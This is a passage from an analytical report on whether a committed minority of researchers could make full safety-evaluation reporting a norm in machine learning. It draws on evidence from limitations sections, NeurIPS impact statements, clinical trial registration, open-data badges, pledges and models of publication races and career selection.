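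This is a clear example of a mandate changing practice. In the preceding two years, some researchers had written limitations sections voluntarily, but no comparable change had followed. Nobody knows how many of them were committed to the practice and how many had included a section only once. The rule also worked without perfect enforcement. EMNLP accepted 30 papers in 2022 that lacked the required section, ten of which did not discuss limitations anywhere under that name.

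The average limitations section covered 1.6 different kinds of limitation at ACL 2020 and 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. But half of the sections are shorter than about 140 words, which leaves fewer than 50 words for each of three limitations.

The most common limitation by 2025 was narrow scope, which appeared in over 65 per cent of limitations sections, up from about 30 per cent in 2020. A typical example is that the authors tested only certain models and the findings may not apply to larger ones. Almost any experiment has this kind of limitation, and admitting it does an author little harm. Only 7.5 per cent of long papers at ACL reported that their method had performed poorly in some respect. Conferences mostly accept papers on methods that work, so this low figure doesn't prove that authors were hiding failures. Thaeprasit and colleagues had no way to check what authors wrote against what those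 authors knew.

Authors also softened their admissions of limitations by putting claims of strong results before them. When the statement directly before a limitation was not itself a limitation, it was a claim of strong results 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8 per cent if the order had been random. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that stated no limitation. Some of these listed topics for future research without saying that the paper had failed to cover them.

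The requirement may also have changed which limitations authors mention. Narrow scope overtook flaws in the method as the most commonly reported limitation at almost exactly the time the section became compulsory. A reluctant author who has to report a limitation will probably pick the least damaging one. But large language models were transforming the field at the same time, and researchers who could afford to test only a few of them had a new and genuine reason to mention scope.

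### One year of broader impact statements

NeurIPS had already tried a requirement closer to safety reporting in 2020, when every paper had to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) report in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that about 9 per cent of submissions left the statement out, though accepted papers had to include one in the final version.

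Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, usually by stating that the requirement did not apply, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy consumption.

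Authors tended to emphasize benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words per statement meaning something like "positive" and 3.6 meaning something like "negative". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a harm without using any such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and reached a similar conclusion. Some statements discussed only benefits, while others described technical consequences, such as a more reliable algorithm, without explaining what these would mean for anyone outside the field.

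Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the broader impact requirement, 37 of whom had submitted papers. The great majority of those 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three-quarters believed the statement did not influence the decision on their paper, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made them think about consequences. The survey was small, and because it was open to anyone who came across it online, it may have attracted people with strong feelings.

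Their confusion was understandable. As Nanayakkara and colleagues point out, the conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. In practice the risk was small, and an author could reasonably conclude that a short, positive statement was enough. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to ethics advisers. The organisers rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

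In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, which they could do anywhere in the paper. The change was a poor test of whether a reporting habit could outlast the rule that created it. The checklist still put some pressure on authors, so the rule never fully disappeared. As Ashurst and colleagues predicted, researchers also found the discussions much harder to count without a separate heading.

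### Present but empty

In Centola's naming game, a player either typed "Mary" or didn't, and her partner saw the choice immediately. The author of a paper has a third option, which is to comply in form only by including a nearly empty section. This may spare her the penalty for leaving the section out, with very little effort.

This can raise the tipping threshold sharply. Take the earlier case in which reviewers penalise only silence and full reporting costs a tenth of the maximum penalty. The threshold there was 10 per cent, which assumes that reviewers always recognise an empty section and treat it as silence. If they recognise it only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. At a quarter of the time it is 40 per cent, and at one time in ten it is 100 per cent. In symbols, the threshold rises from c/p, the net cost of reporting over the maximum penalty, to c/(dp), where d is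 the chance that reviewers recognise an empty section. (This ignores the hour or so that it takes to write an empty section.)

Nobody has measured d for safety evaluations, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. Only 34 per cent of NeurIPS reviewers in 2019 said that the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper. Code is unusually easy to check. Hicsonmez and colleagues could download tens of thousands of repositories automatically and see which contained a program, but a similar search would not reveal the safety tests that an author left out.

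A reviewer who does spot a problem may still have little lasting influence. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what happened after reviewers at ICLR flagged a paper for an ethical concern, such as a threat to privacy or a harmful use. ICLR publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews, so the team could look for later versions of the same papers. They found 446 and compared each with the original:

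| What changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording, such as limitations or claims | 153 (34%) |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors rarely change their research after a flag, since 83 per cent of the papers fall into the first two rows. The result is less discouraging for a reporting norm. An author who adds an honest discussion of harms without redoing the experiment has changed what she reports, and some of the 76 papers with larger changes added safety evaluations. Just over half of the authors therefore changed something relevant. However, the study can't show how many would have made the same changes without a flag. It also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of one, and it doesn't establish whether the reviewers' concerns were justified.

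The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version after a rejection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The next conference would assign new reviewers, who might miss the problem and couldn't know that an earlier reviewer had raised it. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a coin flip. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

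This kind of penalty for not reporting is much weaker than the 10 cents Centola's players lost at every mismatch. An author whose paper is rejected because one reviewer wanted a safety evaluation can spend weeks running one, or submit the same paper elsewhere and hope the reviewers there don't ask for one.

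## Have committed minorities changed reporting in other sciences?

Authors can avoid one demanding reviewer by submitting their paper elsewhere. Medical researchers could do the same until September 2004, when 11 journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, jointly announced that they would stop considering clinical trials that researchers had not entered in a public registry before enrolling patients. This is the best-documented case of a small group changing what other scientists disclose. Later campaigns have relied on rewards or pledges, and their results have been weaker or unmeasured.

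### Eleven journals and a deadline

A trial registry is a public database where researchers state what they are testing and how, before they know the result. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, doctors can look up the other three and ask what happened. Machine learning has no equivalent for safety evaluations.

Appeals to researchers' consciences had achieved little. In 1997, the editors of nearly 100 medical journals declared an "amnesty" for unreported trials and invited researchers to register them. Fahey, a lecturer in general practice who passed on the appeal, reported early on that just over 35 trials had been registered. The amnesty concerned old studies, and the researchers behind them had often moved on and had little to gain. A legal duty worked better. American law already required drug trials for serious conditions to be registered,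 but *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that in mid-2004 companies had registered only 66 per cent of the trials they were obliged to.

*Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) set out the journals' new condition for publication. Researchers starting a trial after 1 July 2005 had to register it before the first patient joined, and those with trials already under way had until 13 September. The statement's 13 signatories wrote that they spoke only for their own journals.

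Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the largest registry before and after the deadline. These are the figures for trials that tested a treatment or other intervention:

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
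| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Including observational studies, the total rose from 13,153 to 22,714, mostly in the weeks around 13 September. When the editors reviewed their policy, Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) reported in *Update on Trials Registration* that the total had passed 40,000 by April 2007.

Other groups besides the editors also influenced registration. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, had opened it to a wider range of trials in October 2004, so some of the university trials could not have been there much earlier. Drug industry associations had endorsed registration in January 2005, after scandals over undisclosed safety problems with Paxil and Vioxx. But neither of these events explains why registrations peaked at the journals' deadline. Company registrations of trials that the law didn't cover also rose from 77 to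 1,348 in under five months.

Clinical trial registration rose sharply in 2005 and stayed high. In *Trends in global clinical trial registration*, Viergever and Li (2015) counted 3,294 newly registered trials worldwide in 2004, 15,752 in 2005 and 23,384 in 2013. The 2005 figure included a backlog of older trials. To account for growth in research, they also compared registrations with publications about trials, and found 12 registrations per 100 publications in 2004, 53 in 2005, and an average of 61 from 2005 to 2013.

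The rise in trial registration did not last everywhere. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* describes a Japanese registry where entries peaked around September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Rapid growth began only in April 2009, two years after the Japanese government made registration a condition of its health research grants. Viergever and Li found that India also needed local measures to encourage and enforce registration. A rule made by a few foreign journals probably mattered less to researchers who didn't expect to publish in them.

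Because the journals imposed a mandate, the rise in registration doesn't count as tipping among researchers. Something closer to tipping could have happened among journals, since no one forced other editors to copy the rule. Many did so within months, but in 2014 only 78 of 168 leading medical journals required registration in their instructions to authors, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*. In another sample of 200 journals, 55 did. Some editors and publishers told interviewers that they didn't want to lose papers to rival journals. A journal that turns away unregistered trials loses those papers, while everyone who relies on medical evidence benefits, so the editors faced a public good problem of their own.

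### Vague entries and late ones

Some companies registered their trials but wrote phrases such as "investigational drug" where the entry should have named the drug. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues warned in *Update on Trials Registration* (May 2005) that the journals would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. That month, 120 of Merck's 132 drug and vaccine trials in the registry had a vague entry for the drug's name. By October, only one of its 184 did. Other companies were slower, and 48 of GlaxoSmithKline's 232 entries were still vague.

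The registry let companies leave another field blank, the trial's main outcome, although the editors had asked for it. Pfizer completed it in 221 of 224 new entries and Novartis in 8 of 239, even though both faced the same journals and the same deadline. Merck's turnaround suggests that empty compliance is easier to stop if somebody defines it in advance and anyone can spot it, as with an entry that doesn't name a drug.

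Timing was harder to enforce. The editors insisted on registration before enrolment because a researcher who registers after seeing some of the data can choose an outcome that already looks promising. Registration before enrolment was not yet the norm in 2007, when Laine and colleagues wrote that registration had gone from the exception to the rule. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, cite a systematic review in which 3 per cent of trials were registered on time in 2009 and 21 per cent in 2013. More recent studies put the share at 59 per cent for trials in rheumatology and 69 per cent for trials in Switzerland.

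Blanco and colleagues also followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without having registered them properly. Most had been registered late, typically by about six months, and 23 had not been registered at all. Eventually 155 of the trials were published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about one in six of the published papers disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* asked researchers with late-registered trials whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who answered, 60 wrongly said yes.

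Editors had already flagged these trials, so they don't show how common late registration is. But they do show that one journal's refusal can have little consequence for an author, even two decades after the rule began. The typical paper in this group came out 12 months after its authors first sent it to *The BMJ*.

### Badges for open data

The editors of the journal *Psychological Science* used a reward instead of a refusal. From January 2014, authors who put their data in a public repository could have a small badge printed at the top of their article. The committed group consisted only of the journal's editors and the Center for Open Science, the non-profit organisation that maintained the rules for the badges. The editors could only grant or withhold the badge, and authors who didn't want one faced no penalty.

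*Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared the journal with four other psychology journals that offered no badges. An average of 2.5 per cent of the journal's articles reported open data before 2014, rising to 39.4 per cent in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals, the average was 3.3 per cent before 2014 and 2.1 per cent afterwards.

The quality of the shared data improved too. Kidwell and colleagues tried to retrieve the data whenever an article said its data were on a website or in a repository. They found the data for every article with a badge, and the data looked complete for 83 per cent of these articles. In the four other journals, they found the data in 41 per cent of cases and data that looked complete in 16 per cent. Complete data do not guarantee a sound analysis, however. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review,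 describes an attempt to recompute the results of 25 articles with badges. The team reproduced the results of nine articles unaided and six more with help from the authors, but could not fully reproduce the other ten.

The badges may not have caused the rise. *Psychological Science* introduced other reforms in the same month, including a requirement that authors disclose any measures and participants they had left out. Researchers who already favoured openness may also have begun sending the journal more of their work.

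A randomised trial avoids these problems. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) offered a badge by email to a random half of the authors who had agreed to take part. Among the papers they could analyse, two of 57 shared data in the group offered a badge and two of 54 in the other group.

The trial was small, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.1 to 9. If 4 per cent of authors share data without a badge, the upper limit corresponds to about a quarter sharing with one. The result is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the rise at *Psychological Science*, but badges could still have a smaller, useful effect. Medical researchers also have to consider patients' privacy. However, Rowhani-Farid and colleagues note that the rise at *Psychological Science* stopped in 2016, and that badges at the journal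 *Biostatistics* were associated with an increase in data sharing of only 7.6 per cent.

The trial was also badly suited to detecting a norm. If badges work because authors see them on colleagues' papers and begin to feel that openness is expected, they would affect both groups, since both read the same journals. A better test would randomise whole journals or subfields and look for a change among authors who were never offered badges. Kidwell and colleagues' data allow a rough check for such a change. By mid-2015, more than a third of articles in one of psychology's best-known journals had open data, but the share in four neighbouring journals had not risen. A year and a half is a short time for a practice to spread, but nothing suggests that this one had begun to.

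### The growth of preregistration

Preregistration applies the idea behind trial registries to other research. Before collecting data, researchers post a dated plan that they can't alter. *Psychological Science* also offered a badge for preregistration, but Kidwell and colleagues left it out of their analysis because studies planned after the badges began would take longer to be published.

Few psychology journals have required preregistration, so it looks more like a practice that spread from author to author than trial registration does. The psychologists Brian Nosek and Stephen Lindsay reported in 2018 that the number of plans posted on the Center for Open Science's website had roughly doubled every year. But that growth started from almost nothing. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues found that only about 3 per cent of a random sample of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 included a preregistered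 study.

Fast growth at such a low level isn't enough to show whether a practice is tipping, since enthusiasts may only be recruiting other enthusiasts. A preregistered plan also benefits its author by countering in advance the suspicion that she chose her analysis to suit the data, which makes it easier to spread than a full safety report.

### What happened to the people who signed

The Peer Reviewers' Openness Initiative is the closest parallel to a group of committed researchers in machine learning. Its members, mostly psychologists, promised that from January 2017 they would not give a full review to any paper unless its authors had made their data and materials public or stated in the paper why they couldn't. Full reporting similarly lets authors withhold dangerous details, as long as they disclose that they have done so.

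Several hundred people signed. The policy soon caused a conflict at a journal of the American Psychological Association, which asked one signatory, Gert Storms, to resign from its editorial board. He refused. Nobody seems to have measured whether the initiative changed what authors disclosed, and its reach was limited. If 500 signatories each reviewed six papers a year, they would see at most 3,000, in a discipline that publishes tens of thousands, so most authors would never have a signatory as a reviewer.

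The Cost of Knowledge, a boycott of the publisher Elsevier, attracted far more people. It began in January 2012, after the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have nothing more to do with Elsevier's journals because of its prices and business practices. Researchers could sign a public pledge not to publish in those journals, not to review for them, or not to do editorial work for them. About 16,000 had signed by 2016.

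In 2016 Storms, Tom Heyman and Pieter Moors also checked whether the signatories had kept their word. They estimated that 38 per cent of those who had promised not to publish with Elsevier had since published with it. Only about 5,000 signatories were clearly still avoiding Elsevier and publishing elsewhere. By then, few new people were signing.

The boycott had one early success. About five weeks after it began, Elsevier withdrew its support for an American bill that would have stopped federal agencies from requiring free access to the research they fund. The publisher's position was easier to change than researchers' habits, perhaps because Elsevier had to consider bad publicity and researchers had to consider their careers when choosing a journal.

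Signatures are therefore a poor measure of a committed minority. If safety reporters lapsed at the same rate, a campaign that wanted 25 per cent of a field still committed after four years would have to sign up about 40 per cent at the start. Some of the lapses are understandable, because most papers have several authors, and a professor who signed may have had a student who needed to publish in a particular journal. Safety reporters would face the same problem whenever their co-authors wanted to leave out a bad result.

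### Pledges that wait for company

Free Our Knowledge, a website that the neuroscientist Cooper Smout launched in 2019, is meant to remove the risk of adopting a research practice before one's colleagues do. Researchers pledge, for example, to preregister a study or publish with open access, but they have to act only once a stated number of colleagues have signed the same pledge. Until then, they can stay anonymous.

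A pledge that takes effect only once enough researchers have signed could help where the main obstacle is standing out. Suppose full reporting becomes worthwhile for an author once 40 per cent of her subfield does it. The first people to report fully would otherwise bear the burden alone, but the pledge lets them wait until 40 per cent have signed and then start together. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, an opinion poll seems to have had much the same effect by giving players a moment to switch.

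It is difficult to choose how many signatures a pledge should need before it takes effect. In a field of 10,000, a pledge that needs 100 will probably take effect, but its signatories will be only 1 per cent of the field and as exposed as before. Raising the threshold to 4,000 protects them, but the pledge may then never take effect. Small subfields offer a way round this, because 40 per cent of the people who test models for one kind of misuse might be only a few dozen.

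A conditional pledge can't solve a public good problem on its own, because a self-interested author would have no reason to keep her promise once enough people had signed. Free Our Knowledge has drawn far fewer signatures than the Elsevier boycott, and there seems to be no published evidence on whether people changed their behavior after their pledges took effect.

### When can open access sustain itself?

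Researchers have built formal models of when a new scholarly practice can sustain itself by studying open-access publishing, which lets anyone read a paper free. *Two scholarly publishing cultures?* (Kopitar, Plohl and colleagues, 2024) compares how much universities in different European countries published with MDPI, a newer open-access publisher with fast reviewing, relative to five large established publishers. The countries fell into two groups, and the gap between the groups' average MDPI shares grew from about 9 percentage points in 2019 to 23 in 2023.

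To explain the split, Kopitar and colleagues let ω be the share of researchers who choose open access, λ the support it gets from outside, such as funders' policies, and k the rate at which its advantage shrinks as more people choose it. The advantage to one researcher is λ − kω, and the share changes over time according to

dω/dt = ω(1 − ω)(λ − kω).

They conclude that when λ is smaller than k, a field can settle either at no open access or at full open access, with a tipping point at λ/k. The equation implies the opposite. Suppose λ is 2 and k is 10, so that λ/k is 20 per cent. At a share of 10 per cent, the advantage is 2 − 1 = 1, so open access grows. At 30 per cent, it is 2 − 3 = −1, so open access shrinks. The field therefore settles at 20 per cent from either side. A committed minority of 15 per cent would not raise that share, because the other researchers would cut back until only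 5 per cent of the field joined them.

A tipping point requires an advantage that *grows* as others join. Let c be the burden the new practice places on a researcher, and let k now be what she gains if everyone else has adopted it. Her advantage is then λ + kω − c. The new practice can sustain itself only if this is positive when everybody follows it, so λ must exceed c − k. Above that critical value, a second stable state exists and the tipping threshold is (c − λ)/k.

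Here is how the threshold moves when c is 10 and k is 6, so that the critical value is 4:

| Outside support (λ) | Share needed to tip the field |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Impossible, because the practice fails even if everyone adopts it |
| 5 | 83% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 9 | 17% |
| Above 10 | None, because the practice pays from the start |

With no outside support, and with k as the penalty for silence, the formula becomes the c/p threshold for reporting when colleagues penalise only silence. Adding λ matters for campaigners because a prize, a badge or credit from a funder might be too small to persuade anyone by itself, yet lower the threshold enough for a committed minority to succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

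The European data can't show which version is right. Countries would split into two groups if they had ended up on opposite sides of a tipping point, but also if they had different rules for promotion and funding. A country's MDPI share correlated at −0.93 with its innovation score, which suggests that lasting differences between countries explain much of the split. MDPI's share is also an imperfect measure of open access, since established publishers offer open access too.

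Habermann and Habermann (2018), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to Open Access*, reach a different result by treating publishers as players who respond to authors. In their model, when publishers accept open access, authors gain by returning to prestigious traditional journals. Publishers then do better by refusing open access and charging high prices, which drives authors towards open access again. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so neither practice becomes permanent. A reporting norm could be unstable in the same way if conferences relaxed their standards whenever most authors were meeting them.

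### What the successes had in common

The medical editors and *Psychological Science* both offered or withheld something that authors wanted when they published, which gave a handful of people more leverage than thousands of signatories had. They also asked for things that an outsider could check in minutes, such as a dated registry entry or a file that opens. Complying took little work, since registering a trial means filling in about 20 fields, and a psychologist who shares her data has already collected the data. Full safety reporting takes more work and is harder to check.

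None of these campaigns shows ordinary authors changing a discipline's reporting norms by example alone. Preregistration might yet become such a case, but evidence from 2014 to 2017 shows that only a small minority had adopted it.

The published record probably also overstates how often committed minorities succeed. People write up campaigns that are large, successful or backed by a journal with data to analyse, and nobody counts a pledge that gathers 30 names and fades away. The null result on badges may be known only because it came from a trial with a registered protocol. Campaigners for safety reporting could likewise publish their target, their starting numbers and the date on which they will count again before they ask anyone to sign.

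## What differs in a field that rewards novelty over reporting?

Campaigners in machine learning would have to recruit people whose careers depend mainly on publishing something new, and often on publishing it first. The field lacks most of the conditions that let a quarter of the players change the convention in the naming game. It also grows so fast that a committed quarter of researchers could shrink to an eighth within two years, even if none of them gave up.

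### What the field rewards

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, marking every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Performance came up in 96 of the papers and novelty in 77. Ninety-eight never mentioned that the work might have bad effects, one mentioned it and one discussed it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, adds that the papers' authors mostly stressed the novelty of a method or a theoretical result. A careful account of how an existing kind of model fails is not a new method or a new theoretical result.

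This evidence is about the past, since the papers predate the NeurIPS impact statements. The team read only each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, so they would have missed a safety test in an appendix. Citations also measure what other researchers noticed, which may differ from what reviewers demanded.

In a smaller check with a similar result, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, against a proposed code of conduct for safety research. All eight scored zero out of two on the code's standard for full reporting. A paper can therefore become one of the best known in alignment without full reporting, but the scores don't measure how common full reporting is, because Navaie chose the papers for variety and did most of the scoring alone.

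In explaining their submission rules for 2027, the ICLR chairs wrote that reviewers judge whether a paper's main claims have convincing evidence and whether its finding is new, unexpected and important. A paper with no safety evaluation can meet both criteria, because leaving out a test doesn't make any of its claims false.

Novelty isn't the only thing that matters for acceptance, though. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025) found that papers were more likely to be accepted when their authors replied to reviewers promptly and substantively, often despite early scepticism. Clearer writing and earlier submission were also associated with acceptance. These are only correlations, but they suggest mixed prospects for an author who reports a failed safeguard. She can explain the failure to reviewers, but running the test may have delayed her submission.

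### Waiting for an answer

Unlike a player in the naming game, an author has no partner to match, so only reviewers, readers and employers who care about reporting can penalise her for silence. The less they care, the higher the tipping threshold. If colleagues penalise only silence, the threshold is c/p, where c is what an author loses on balance by reporting and p is the maximum penalty.

Authors also wait a long time to learn whether their papers are accepted. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the paper deadline for 6 May and the decision date for 24 September, 20 weeks later. An author who waited for each decision before submitting another paper would need 17 years to get as many chances to adjust as players had in one naming game.

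The decisions are hard to learn from, too. NeurIPS has twice given a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), by the same researchers, estimates from public scores that two readings of one ICLR paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027.

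Suppose a full safety appendix raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25 to 35 per cent, which would be a large effect. An author would have to compare about 330 papers that had the appendix with 330 that didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, so no author will learn from her own experience whether reporting makes acceptance more likely.

Slow feedback doesn't change the threshold, c/p, but authors may not react until years after the field has crossed it. The committed group then has to hold out longer, or be larger to win by a given date. Slowness may have one advantage, since faster feedback discouraged would-be instigators in Andreoni's experiment. Noisy feedback does raise the threshold, because the average penalty for silence is smaller when a reviewer who objects to it changes the outcome only some of the time.

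Nobody seems to have measured how many people read safety appendices. An author who opens two a year and copies what most of the last 12 did would be drawing on six years of papers, many of them from before any campaign began. If readers noticed only half of all full reports, a field in which everyone reported would look evenly split to them. Low visibility therefore raises the share of committed people needed to make reporting the norm, and it can remove the tipping point. Authors could make their reports easier to notice by giving the main safety result in the abstract.

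### Racing to be first

Weeks spent on safety evaluations matter more when somebody else may publish first. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model a race to solve one important problem, in which the winner gets a prize V and everybody else gets nothing. Each researcher has some amount h of scientific capital, such as skill, staff and equipment. Her chance of winning is her share of H, the total capital in the race. Entering costs her F, and while she races she gives up other work worth x per unit of capital in each period. If the problem has difficulty d, her expected payoff is

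(V − dx)(h/H) − F.

In their example, V is 20, d is 5, x is 1 and F is 4. Each racer's expected payoff is therefore 15 times their share of the racers' total capital, minus 4. Alice has a capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. If Alice and Bob race, Bob has a third of their combined capital and expects to gain 1. Carol would expect to lose by joining them, so she stays out.

Suppose that Bob always reports fully, that Alice and Carol never do, and that reporting adds 2 to Bob's cost of entry. Bob would then expect to lose 1 by entering, so he turns to other work. Carol enters in his place because she now expects to gain about 0.3. Bob has kept his commitment and the race still has two entrants, but neither reports. If a rule added the same 2 to everyone's cost, Bob still wouldn't enter. Only Alice would, and the expected time to a solution would rise by half.

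If the tests come after the discovery, they may delay publication instead, giving rivals time to publish first. Bergstrom and colleagues assume that a solution is equally likely to arrive in any week, however long people have been working on the problem. If an author's rivals would need 26 weeks on average, a four-week delay gives them a 14 per cent chance of publishing first. In a crowded area where they would need ten weeks on average, the chance is 33 per cent. She can avoid this risk by posting a preprint immediately and adding the evaluations later, but by then people may be using her model.

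The assumption that the winner takes everything exaggerates the danger. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that structural biology teams who lost a race to publish received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. The model also assumes that researchers know one another's abilities, which would make it unusually easy for Bob to see that he should leave.

In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan simulated scientists who choose how much data to collect. A larger sample takes longer to collect and gives rivals more time to publish first. In the simulation, the habits of successful scientists spread, and samples shrank when publishing first was rewarded.

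Higher start-up costs for each study reduced the problem in their model, because scientists then gained less from hurrying to the next one. Full reporting might have a similar effect if every author had to do it, but it is a handicap when only the committed do it. Large rewards for negative results, however, made samples smaller, so a prize for publishing failed safeguards might encourage hurried tests. The main objection to applying the model here is that it concerns how much data scientists collect, not what they disclose about tests they have already run.

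In *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, the philosopher Remco Heesen (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by considering a single scientist rather than a population of competitors. She wants as much credit as possible and decides how fast to work. Faster work is less likely to be reproducible, and peer reviewers can't reliably tell whether a result is reproducible. She can earn credit for a result that later fails, while society benefits mainly from results that hold up, so she works faster than is best for society.

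Heesen's argument assumes that scientists care only about credit. Members of a committed minority by definition care about something else, so the argument applies instead to the colleagues they are trying to persuade. It also gives conditions under which the problem arises, and those conditions could change, for instance if readers checked results before giving credit for them.

### When the news is bad

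An author doesn't know how much she stands to lose by reporting in full until she has run the tests. Suppose that writing up the results takes two weeks, that reporting an embarrassing result does as much harm as losing another four weeks, and that the penalty for silence grows in proportion to the share of colleagues who report, up to the equivalent of eight weeks. If only silence is penalized, an author with good results is better off reporting once 25 per cent of her colleagues do, while an author with bad results is better off waiting until 75 per cent do. If six authors in ten have good results, reporting spreads to those six and stops, so the bad results are never reported.

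The economist Paul Milgrom's argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) suggests that sceptical readers could break this deadlock. If readers assume that a silent author has something to hide, her silence harms her as much as the bad result would, without anyone having to organise a penalty. She may as well publish the result, and in the example her threshold falls from 75 to 25 per cent.

The argument that readers will take silence as a sign of bad results fails if they can't tell whether an author ran any tests, which is usually the case in machine learning. Readers may also be too trusting. In laboratory games run by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and receivers who didn't get repeated feedback weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld. Readers of research papers rarely get such feedback. An author who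 fears a bad result can also choose not to run the test.

Reviewers could make the harm worse. In Arbuzov and colleagues' study of ICLR scores, about three in ten papers that weren't withdrawn had one score well below the rest. The conference accepted 53 per cent of these papers when the low-scoring reviewer later raised the score, and 19 per cent when the reviewer didn't. The records don't show whether the change in score influenced the decision. If it did, one reviewer who mistook an honest failure rate for a weak result could greatly reduce a paper's chance of acceptance.

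### Careful laboratories and their students

Rewards for novelty influence other researchers but not the committed minority, who report safety evaluations regardless. The minority can still lose ground if its members publish less and therefore train fewer future laboratory heads.

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016) simulated a field that rewards productivity. Laboratories that take more care with each study produce fewer false positives but test fewer hypotheses. From time to time a laboratory closes, and the most productive of a random sample of laboratories founds a new one that inherits its methods, with small random changes. Care declines over the generations and false findings multiply, although nobody cheats or plans ahead. Having laboratories replicate one another's work slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

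Suppose committed reporters publish 20 per cent fewer papers than other researchers, and each laboratory's students start new laboratories in proportion to the number of papers it publishes. A committed minority of 25 per cent would then shrink to 21 per cent after one academic generation and 15 per cent after three, which is slow enough for a campaign to finish its work.

Fierce competition for jobs would make the committed minority shrink much faster. Suppose other candidates average ten papers and committed candidates average eight, both with a standard deviation of three. If employers set a bar that one in ten of the other candidates can clear, only about one in 40 of the committed candidates will clear it. If committed candidates made up a quarter of the applicants, they would then get 8 per cent of the jobs.

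In *The natural selection of good science* (2021), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin responded to Smaldino and McElreath with a model in which laboratories can spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful work could then survive, even without replication. Smaldino and McElreath's result therefore depends on what laboratories can do to succeed besides working faster.

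Another reason to expect weaker selection against reporting is that careless laboratories in the 2016 model both finish sooner and get false positives they can publish, while a laboratory that leaves out its safety evaluations only finishes sooner. Reporting might also help students who apply to employers that value it, much as releasing code seems to bring citations. The model's assumption that students copy their laboratory's habits is also doubtful. If commitment comes from personal conviction, it could survive a shortage of committed supervisors.

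### A field of newcomers

Growth can dilute a committed minority much sooner than selection can. If a field of 10,000 researchers, 2,500 of them committed, grows by 40 per cent a year and no newcomer is committed, it has 19,600 members after two years and the committed share has fallen from 25 to 13 per cent. To keep its share at 25 per cent, the group would need to recruit 1,000 of the 4,000 newcomers in the first year alone.

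A growth rate of 40 per cent is realistic for conference papers. Arbuzov and colleagues counted 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, a rise of 42 per cent in the last year. ICLR's reviewed papers rose 115 per cent, from 18,791 for its 2026 conference to 40,458 for 2027.

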